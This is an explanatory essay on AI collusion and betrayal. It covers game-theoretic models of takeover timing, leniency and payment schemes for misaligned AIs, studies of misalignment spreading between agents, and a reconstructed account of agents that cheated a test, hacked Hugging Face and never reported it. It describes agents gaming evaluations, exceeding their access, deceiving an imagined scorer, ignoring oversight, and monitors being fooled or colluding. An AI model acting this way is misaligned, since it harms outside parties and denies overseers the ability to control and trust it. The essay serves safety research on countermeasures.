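Suppose an AI with no rivals yet has a 1% chance of defeating humans. If that chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by 50%, then after six years it has a 64% chance of defeating humans and is one of about 11 AIs competing for control. Its chance of ending up in charge has risen from 1% to about 5.6%, so it does better to wait. If instead its chance of defeating humans grows by 50% a year while the number of AIs doubles, its chance of ending up in charge falls to about 0.2%, and it should attack immediately, however poor the odds. On this model, weak and slowly improving AIs are the most likely to attack early.

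The pressure to break ranks may be greatest on an AI whose developer is about to replace it. The new version might have slightly different aims, and if the old version cares only about its own, it could regard its successor as an enemy. It might try to sabotage the new version, or warn the developer that the new version is dangerous.

A misaligned AI that informs on a rival removes a competitor and makes humans more inclined to trust the informer. Several AIs might also work together against whichever one was closest to taking over. For example, an AI that needed humans alive would have to stop another whose plan would kill them all.

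Betrayal would not always help humans, however. An AI could encourage a rival to make a limited attack, in the hope that frightened governments would slow the development of new AIs. The attack would look like a warning shot, but the slowdown would also give the AI that arranged it more time.

The model leaves out any reason for an AI to fear failure. An AI that values its present existence, or expects some reward for ordinary work, has something to lose from a hopeless attack. The model also assumes that only one AI can win, whereas rivals might agree to split the gains or build a joint successor. The argument for early betrayal is therefore much stronger if AIs cannot trust each other to honour such a deal.

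### Why a promise to share may not hold

Wars between states raise a similar puzzle. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so they would do better to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce. One common explanation for why they sometimes fight anyway is that neither can commit to keeping an agreement if it later becomes strong enough to break it.

Suppose two AIs can take over together and win resources worth 100, which they have agreed to split equally. After the takeover, either can break the agreement and fight for everything. A fight destroys 10, so the winner gets 90. If the two are equally strong, each can expect 0.5 × 90 = 45 from fighting. That is less than the promised 50, so both keep the agreement.

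Now suppose A is stronger and would win 80% of the time. A can expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 from fighting, so it does better by breaking its promise. B can expect only 0.2 × 90 = 18. They might avoid a fight by agreeing on a new split, but A would accept nothing below 72, which leaves B at most 28. B can work this out before the takeover, so it should not trust A's promise of 50. In this example, an equal split is safe only if A's chance of winning a fight is no more than about 56%.

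This affects whether B reports the plot. With the reward and penalty from the monitor's decision rule (r = 8 and c = 5), B would stay silent if it could count on getting 50 from a successful takeover and the chance of success was above 24%. That threshold rises to 39% if B expects 28, and to 57% if it expects 18. If the takeover made A strong enough to win 95% of fights, B could expect as little as 4.5, which is less than the reward for reporting, so B would do better to report even a plot that was certain to succeed.

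A cannot solve this by promising more, because B doubts that A will keep its promises. A could reward B in advance, although an AI that has not yet taken over may have little to offer. Or B could keep control of something that A will still need, such as the power stations that supply its computers. A might also keep its word to protect its reputation if there were other AIs whose help it wanted later. Without such safeguards, B's best time to betray A is before the takeover, while humans can still reward it. If A expects B to betray it, it may decide not to tell B about the plan.

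### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities deliberately create this kind of distrust. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to confess and provide evidence can escape punishment entirely, while those that cooperate later get smaller reductions, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions based on how early and how fully they cooperated.

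The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. More confessions might mean that the programme is exposing more cartels, or that there are more to expose. A very successful programme could eventually lead to fewer confessions by deterring firms from forming cartels. Payments to individual informants may also help. The same paper cites research suggesting that US bounty schemes, in financial regulation and related areas, can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips.

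The paper proposes a similar race to confess for AIs. The first agent to abandon the collusion and hand over the relevant logs would escape penalties and keep or even increase its rewards. Companies could also pay bounties for confirmed accusations, much as in coup-proofing, or run AIs whose only purpose is to detect collusion.

Informers might need protection as well as rewards. The paper describes a design for pricing software in which a regulator guarantees the income of the first program to abandon a price-fixing arrangement if the others retaliate by cutting their own prices. In theory, the guarantee is enough to start a race to cut prices, and the regulator never has to pay. A monitor that reports an agent might likewise need protection from the agent's allies, who could tamper with the monitor's records or give it poor ratings.

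Several features of AIs make leniency harder to apply. An AI may have learned a collusive habit in training without recognising it as collusion, so it would not know to confess it. Developers can easily copy, alter or reset AIs, so it may be unclear which AI should receive a penalty or reward. An AI might also offer only a summary of its own reasoning as evidence, which is harder for investigators to check than a firm's emails. Evidence is less of a problem in the running example, because the monitor can point to log entries and the company can check whether its passwords are on the outside machine.

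The measures can also interfere with each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that restricting communication might prevent agents from reporting collusion. A company that followed Drexler's advice would therefore need to limit contact between its AIs while giving each of them a reliable way to report to a human. The paper's proposals are mostly conceptual, and it does not test them.

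Unlike most cartels, a takeover attempt also threatens to abolish the authority that could punish it. A firm that stays silent about a cartel remains at risk of a fine for years, whereas a successful takeover would end the AIs' risk of punishment. An offer of leniency is therefore most persuasive early, while the AIs still expect humans to stay in charge.

### Paying misaligned AIs to come forward

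*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an essay that argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement, proposes paying AIs as well as sparing them punishment. An AI that admitted it wanted to disempower humans would get an amnesty and an immediate reward that it valued, such as money for a cause it cared about or time to run in a secure environment. The essay suggests that such an admission could be worth tens of thousands of dollars or more. The payment must not give the AI resources it could use for a takeover.

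Humans would also promise AIs with long-term aims much larger compensation later, once humans had solved alignment and become rich enough to pay it easily. By then, they might be able to check which AIs had helped, including some that had passed up a chance to do harm that nobody would have noticed at the time.

The essay works out when such a promise would be enough. Let H be the value to the AI of the compensation and T the value to it of an AI takeover, both compared with getting nothing while humans stay in control. Let h be the chance that humans stay in control even if the AI works against them, and d the amount by which its help would raise that chance. The AI does better by helping humans if

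H·h > (T − H)·d

which is the same as H > T·d/(h + d). Suppose a takeover is worth 1,000 to the AI. If humans have an 81% chance of staying in control with its help and 80% otherwise, compensation worth a little over 12 is enough. If they have only a 51% chance without its help, the compensation has to be worth about 370. Humans can thus win over an AI with little influence quite cheaply, but an AI whose help would be decisive is much more expensive.

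The essay also suggests training successive models differently, so that a misaligned new model would at least have different aims from the previous one. This would lower T for the older model, because a takeover by its successor would be worth less to it. But an AI in this position might attack before its developer replaced it, according to the argument about rivals. Offering it compensation would give it an alternative to attacking.

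### Objections to rewarding AIs

An AI may not believe that humans will pay, since they might lose interest after winning, or a different group of humans might be in charge by then. If the AI in the example thinks there is only a 10% chance of payment, the offers have to be ten times larger. An AI with little influence would need about 120, which humans might still be able to offer. The more influential one would need about 3,700, far more than a takeover is worth to it, so humans might have nothing to offer that would change its mind. To make the promise more credible, the essay suggests setting money aside, publishing the commitment where AIs will read it, and paying the first AIs that come forward.

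Misaligned AIs might trust each other more than they trust humans. The essay considers this unlikely for an AI of roughly human ability that would have to rely on a future, more advanced AI. Such an AI can talk openly with humans, but knows almost nothing about the future AI or whether it will feel obliged to reward it. The essay is less optimistic about AIs above human level that could take over together. They might communicate in secret and find ways to prove that they would keep their promises. They could also try to outbid humans, who would offer only a limited amount for an AI's help. If that help raised humans' chance of winning by one percentage point, they would not give the AI more than 1% of the future.

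An AI may also be unable to tell a real conspiracy from a test, which can help humans by making it more willing to report another AI. The monitor in the earlier example stays silent at a 40% chance of success because silence is worth 17 and reporting is worth 8. In a test, silence is worth −5, so the monitor does better to report if it thinks the chance of a test is above 41%. However, an AI that is good at recognising tests could report every fake conspiracy and keep quiet about the real one, giving the company a false sense of security.

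The same uncertainty makes an amnesty harder to offer. A misaligned AI might suspect that the offer is a trick to make it confess, and that the company will then retrain it and pay nothing. If the company often deceives its AIs in tests, they have good reason to suspect this. The company could promise never to fake an offer of compensation, even if it continued to fake plots, but this would help only if the AIs believed the promise.

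Rewards can also produce false confessions. Companies normally teach an AI a behaviour by rewarding it during training, which adjusts the AI's weights to make the behaviour more likely. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* warns that if companies rewarded admissions of misalignment in this way, AIs would learn to call themselves misaligned whether or not they were. The compensation therefore has to be something a misaligned AI already wants, and the company must keep it separate from training.

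False accusations against other AIs may be harder to avoid. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 agents are plotting, and monitors report 90% of the plotters but also accuse 1% of the innocent agents. The company would receive 9 true reports and about 100 false ones. Rewarding only the accusations it can confirm would discourage fabrication, but a monitor with good but incomplete evidence might then decide not to report. A scheming monitor might also forgo the reward and falsely accuse an honest AI, so that the company would shut that AI down before it could report the monitor.

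## The view that AIs can act together without agreeing to

Misaligned AIs could act together without agreeing to, because they share a weakness or copy what others are doing. The arguments for collusion and for betrayal both assume instead that the AIs bargain with each other.

Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, sets out this view in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). He wrote the essay after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. He is concerned about AIs whose aims go wrong only in particular circumstances. For example, an agent might behave well for months and then cheat when it gets stuck on a difficult test. Other copies of the model have the same weights, so they would probably cheat too if they got stuck in the same way.

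Anderson therefore thinks researchers should worry more about "sudden turns" by large groups of agents, which could begin without a secret agreement or a signal. A sudden turn could happen even if models have no hidden aims that persist from one context to another, which developers sometimes cite as a reason current models are safe. Anderson considers these correlated failures less dangerous than a coordinated plot by scheming AIs, but thinks AI companies underestimate them. He says they could happen if misaligned ideas or behaviour spread from agent to agent, or if something in a shared environment affected many agents at once.

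### Spread from one agent to another

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers instructed one agent to believe in an ideology and spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. They had a language model rewrite these instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread the ideology best. They counted another agent as converted if its own memory file clearly promoted the ideology at the end.

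A love of whales spread among agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which abandoned their project so they could write software for translating whale calls. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Some of the converted Gemini agents discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. The converted agents rarely did anything seriously harmful, though in one of 20 trials they sent a command to the cloud system that hosted them. The ideologies spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convert the rest.

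In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything except what they had saved in files. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages that asked agents to do something specific, such as installing a program from an unknown source. Agents that had saved the message in a file that automatically became part of their instructions converted 55% of the agents they met, while those that had saved it elsewhere converted 17%. An idea tends to keep spreading if each converted agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability of converting each one, so two meetings each would be enough for the first group, and the second would need about six.

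Ideologies tended to become milder as agents retold them. After several meetings, one message about AI supremacy had turned into an offer to keep the computer system in order until humans decided what it was for. The versions that lasted usually included an instruction to copy at least part of the text word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the converted one to remove the message from its instructions. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

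Anderson accepts that these risks are currently easy to mitigate, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm. It is also unclear how much the agents in the July attack influenced each other. They probably would not have found each other's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may only have encouraged what they were already inclined to do.

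A later paper, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), suggests that some kinds of spread are harder to stop. Every leading model it evaluated could pass on misaligned goals by writing misaligned content into memories that later agents inherited. In 18% of runs this happened even though the researchers had given the first agent only misaligned values, with no explicit goal or instruction to spread them. Having a Claude Opus model audit the agents reduced the rate of spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory reduced it to 11%, though the agents could still pass the goals on through other files.

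Agents might also influence each other without any visible message, because apparently meaningless text can bias a language model. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried every three-digit number on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They found, for example, that telling it to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then arranged six copies in a chain and told the first to share its love of a number with the next, excluding the few conversations that mentioned the animal. With the most effective number, the first agent named lions about 66 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent did so about six times as often.

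The same method had much less effect on honesty. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that lowered the model's accuracy on a quiz about common misconceptions with numbers that raised it. The third agent's scores differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. This difference is far too small to turn an agent against its developer, but a filter that searched the messages for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

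Either kind of spread could eventually create the sort of AIs that bargain. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that an AI that is aligned when a company deploys it could become a consistent schemer through changes to its long-term memory, though selection of memories during deployment will probably be weaker and more benign than selection of behaviour in training. But another Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, argues that spread during deployment is the most plausible near-term route to AIs that consistently work against humans.

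### A shared trigger

Agents that never communicate could still turn against their developer at the same time. Many of an AI company's agents may work in the same code repository or read the same website. Anderson suggests that a persuasive idea, or a phrase that happens to trigger bad behaviour, could affect every agent that came across it there. In the worst case he imagines, all the agents working in a developer's main repository suddenly attempt a takeover.

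He cites no experiment on this route, but Weckbecker and colleagues' search for effective numbers shows how it might work, since one number biased every copy of the model in the same direction. The effect was specific to the model. In a mixed group, agents running other models might also come to love the number 613, but they would not associate it with lions. Using several models would therefore give a company some protection against such triggers, though it might give less against an ordinary argument that convinced many models.

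A shared trigger could let AIs attempting a takeover start at about the same time, but it would not divide the work between them. If a hundred agents responded to the same trigger by copying the same passwords, none of them would have done whatever the attempt required next. They could communicate and assign each other tasks, but if they had different aims, or each put its own session first, they would then have to decide whether to trust each other.

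### Groups that behave worse than their members

An AI is corrigible if it lets humans oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of AIs may not be corrigible even if every AI in it is.

Agrawal and colleagues extend *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper about a single AI that is unsure what a human wants. The AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Waiting is attractive because the human will probably stop the AI if the action would be harmful. They call an AI corrigible if it estimates that waiting is at least as good as acting or switching itself off.

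In their example, two AIs each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a fixed budget. Each AI expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes chooses badly. If AI B were switched off, AI A would wait for the manager, because waiting would be worth 0.49 to it and launching 0.48. The same is true of B if A is switched off. When both are running, their expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first (neither would choose to switch itself off):

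| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.39, 0.40 | −0.18, 0.39 |
| **A launches** | 0.41, 0.03 | −0.10, 0.10 |

A does better by launching its campaign whether B waits or launches. B can predict this, so it launches too, and both end up with less than if both had waited. Each launches partly because the manager might run only the other's campaign if it waits. The AIs have bypassed human control without agreeing to, and neither had any general wish to escape it.

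Agrawal and colleagues also describe two countries whose AIs detect a threat to undersea cables. Each AI gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval. If one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, much like Christiano's two situations in which AIs either all side with humans or all rebel. But in this example, each AI may be trying to serve its own government.

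A group of corrigible AIs stays corrigible if the combined value of their actions is the sum of the values of each action alone. Small departures from this can change the result. In one version of the model, an AI waits as long as it expects its action to be worth no more than 0.5. Suppose it expects 0.4, but acting alongside another AI would add 0.15. If it expects the other AI to act, it values its own action at 0.55 and no longer waits. The model assumes that the AIs answer to one human, choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues say that communication could make the problem better or worse.

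Some experimental evidence suggests that groups of AIs can behave worse than their members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. One task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. On average, the teams did better at the business goals but followed the developer's published ethical standards less closely. On the consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded cases where an AI had refused the task. They do not claim that every model behaves this way.

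Agents working on small parts of a task tended to lose sight of its ethical limits. Some agents refused to take part, but the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A refusal may therefore do little to stop a takeover attempt if other agents can do the same work, even if nobody planned to exclude the agent that refused. Pressure to conform could have a similar effect. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that groups of individually aligned agents could settle into misaligned positions because they followed each other.

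### Monitors that miss an attack without meaning to

If AIs fail in correlated ways, a monitor that runs the same model as the agent it watches may miss an attack without intending to help it. In the running example, suppose the agent finds an outdated note in the company's files that seems to authorise copying passwords to an outside machine, and accepts it because that makes its job easier. A monitor running the same model may find the note just as convincing. The reasons the agent gives in its log might also persuade the monitor, although Anderson says it is unclear whether misaligned ideas can spread to monitors this way.

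This monitor mistakes the log for a normal one, whereas a colluding monitor would recognise the theft and pass the log anyway. A larger reward for reporting or an offer of leniency would therefore not help. The company would do better to use a monitor that makes different mistakes.

The company may be unable to tell whether the monitor was fooled or colluding. In both cases, it finds that its passwords are gone and that the monitor approved the log. It could read the monitor's reasoning, but a colluding monitor might have written an innocent explanation. It could also show the monitor a similar theft without the misleading note. A monitor that was fooled by the note should now report the theft, while one that was protecting the agent might approve it again. But a colluding monitor that recognised the test would also report the theft.

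Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, which he says is usually the case already. Ideally it would also come from a different model family, which is less common. He bases this on the July attack and cites no experiment that compares monitors. The studies of spread give his advice some indirect support, since models differ in what influences them. But models from different developers can still share weaknesses. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages that asked agents to carry out actions, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. A company would need to check whether its monitor and its agents are susceptible to the same influences.

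Running the monitor on a different model would not help if it never saw enough of the attack. Anderson points to a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign and got past its safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. A monitor that reads one agent's log at a time could miss such an attack whichever model it ran on.

### How far unplanned action could go

Agents that turn against a company without a shared plan may all stop at once. If they all relied on the same misleading note, the company could stop them by deleting it. Plotters might have prepared for discovery, for instance by agreeing that some would behave well until the others had been caught. Agents that were only imitating each other would not have arranged for any to hold back. They would also be less likely to take over if none of them was aiming to.

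Anderson thinks swarms will tend to develop more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a swarm, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal may try harder to spread it. If humans or accidents break up some swarms, the survivors will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden, which he takes to mean the most ambitious.

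The argument about recruitment is the most convincing of these, but agents with modest goals may also recruit others when they get stuck. Anderson thinks this is what happened in July, and he concedes that the swarm remained focused on getting the answers to its test. A swarm could also be very persistent about cheating on tests without being ambitious. Anderson considers it more speculative that goals become more ambitious within a swarm, and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily once an agent tries to spread them. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and agents that retold an ideology in their own words usually made it less extreme.

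## Whether separate AI instances can organise a long attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on whether separate AI instances can organise an attack and keep it going for days. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They were trying to cheat on a test, but AIs attempting a takeover would face some of the same practical problems, such as dividing the work and carrying on when individual instances stopped running.

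In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from their messages and from records of their actions and reasoning.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into software by using a particular weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target system. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, many with enough computing budget to run for several days.

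Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% were. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, by OpenAI's own count, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them left a message asking other agents for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on what became a shared message board.

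The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an AI scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI made no such check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer they imagined.

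They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and a way to extract data from the company's servers early the next morning. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and reached private repositories and credentials. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later said that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, from the Finnish technology site ETN.

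### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how they behave. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AIs safely even if they are misaligned. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

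OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though Wijk and colleagues briefly mention some earlier activity. That excluded most of what the agents had done in training and everything they did after Hugging Face shut them out. The researchers also could not run the main model, so they could not test, for instance, whether its agents would have reported the attack if OpenAI had given them an easy way to do so.

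OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld details such as the size of some agents' budgets, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their editorial decisions, but they stand by their findings.

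There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. This created a more unusual limitation, because instances of Sol were reviewing the conduct of other instances of Sol and of the agents that had worked with them. A company has the same problem when it monitors an agent with a copy of that agent.

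The researchers caught no Sol agent lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. It may have been covering for the other agent or just showing poor judgement. The researchers also worried that reading so many records of agents colluding might encourage Sol to collude.

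The researchers counted messages largely by searching the board for recurring patterns of text, so those figures depend much less on Sol's judgement than the findings about the agents' motives and deceptions do. Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

### How the agents divided the work

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. The other 500 may not have refused, since agents came and went over several days. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. The share taking part was about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could extract data from Hugging Face, and then rose quickly.

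About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model and about 5% were instances of Sol, so the attack is mostly evidence about cooperation between copies of the same model. Sol was underrepresented among the attackers, since it accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board. Its instances may have been less inclined to join, or they may have been running at different times.

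Nobody had put any agent in charge. One agent, PHASEONE[big], became an important coordinator after the agent that had started the board passed its notes to it. The two had the same task, but PHASEONE[big] had a much larger remaining budget. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work originating with PHASEONE[big]. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned the rest to separate parts of the job.

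Passing on notes is particularly useful in a long attack because an instance stops when it finishes its task or runs out of budget, and a new instance starts without knowing what earlier ones learned. The board let new agents continue unfinished work, and many agents took care to leave their findings there before they stopped.

The agents could also start cooperating again after humans had unknowingly disrupted it. In early July, heavy use by earlier agents had overloaded the system that hosted their messages. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that the people responding to the outage did not know that the agents had been communicating there. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had set up two boards. The agent that started the more popular one did not know about the other. The old plan had not survived, but copies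 of the same model facing the same difficulty had the same idea. This correlated behaviour brought them into contact, and they then began to cooperate deliberately.

Other models might not collaborate as readily as OpenAI's internal model. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it had trained the model for "persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities". OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the incident that agents had also found ways to communicate without its permission during training in May and June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found evidence that its training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the attack.

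Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it was very long-lived. Some experiments disabled the agent that tried them, so only other agents could use the results. But the researchers could not tell how much of the cooperation was useful and how much was a distraction. The agents sometimes spread mistakes as efficiently as discoveries. For example, one agent wrongly predicted when some of their systems would next restart, and persuaded others to rush their plans to be ready in time.

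### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of these agents accepted a worse result for themselves so that other instances could do better, a possibility raised in an earlier section. They volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. PHASEONE[big] assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, especially from agents that had little budget left.

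Many of the volunteers had less to lose than this suggests. Agents that had seen the correct flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the imagined scorer to notice and fail them whatever they did next. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

In such cases, a little concern for others may be enough to make an agent volunteer. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and can give this up to raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. Together, the others would gain an average of 0.3 passes, while the volunteer would lose 0.02. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than about 7% of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would lose more than the others gained, so it would refuse even if it cared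 about them as much as itself.

One agent did put its own result first. It had proposed a way for agents to send information about the scorer to the board after they had finished, and several others tried it. When its own turn came, it dropped the more ambitious version it had planned because it decided that version was too likely to make it fail.

The researchers noticed almost no free-riding, in which an agent benefits from a joint project but leaves the work to others. Agents could have worked only on their own tasks while others looked for a general way to cheat. A small number did, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and only a few made explicit trades.

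The agents' own interests explain much of this. Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping the group or returning a favour, and 25 were following an assignment. The researchers did not check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most of the agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and they gave up little by sharing what they learned.

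### Broken agreements and mistaken identities

As the group grew, the agents developed rules for managing shared work. An agent could announce a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or veto a proposal. A shared file could have an owner, and only the owner was allowed to change it. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not reply. Another agent had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

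Nothing forced an agent to follow these rules, and some did not. One agent complained that many others were ignoring a hold. Another proposed a risky action and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. A third found that another agent had overwritten its work despite its hold. It suspected that agent was reckless or hostile, and rushed to undo the change.

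The agents also had trouble knowing who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically, which showed that each came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board had 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

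A signature lets an agent build a reputation under one name, which might help AIs that want to cooperate for longer. But the signature does not show whether the agent is honest or will keep a promise.

Even unsigned promises had some influence on the agents. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and that the information could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have decided to run the experiment, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did.

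KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that AIs may sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. The test was easy, though, because the agent believed it had already failed its task. In a takeover attempt, an AI would be most tempted to break a promise when it had a lot to gain.

### Why nobody told a human

The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. In the transcripts that the researchers checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

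Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, from an email account that the agents had gained access to by hacking. Another agent, which probably also joined the attack, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent complied.

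During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents refused tasks on ethical grounds, but this did little to stop it. OpenAI found that other agents carried on in their place, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. Much the same happened in the simulated organisations that Shen and colleagues studied.

No agent is known to have reported the attack to a human. The researchers had Sol search all the transcripts for agents that tried to do so or considered it. After removing false alarms, they found three to six agents that had briefly considered it. Sol could have missed others, since it missed some cases in another search. But if Sol was biased in the agents' favour, it would have had little reason to hide these cases. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) provides some evidence that does not depend on Sol. It reports that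 OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced the breach.

The few agents that considered raising the alarm gave mundane reasons for not doing so. One decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Neither it nor the others looked for another way to reach a human. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were a suitable authority. For example, one that saw a secret key in some logs posted an urgent request for other agents to contain the leak.

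The agents' behaviour looks more like indifference to human oversight than a pact to evade it. They worked hard to deceive the imagined scorer and get past automated security checks, but Sol found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. Still, the effect was the same as if they had agreed to stay silent. If each of the 700 attackers had even a 1% independent chance of reporting, OpenAI would have received about seven reports.

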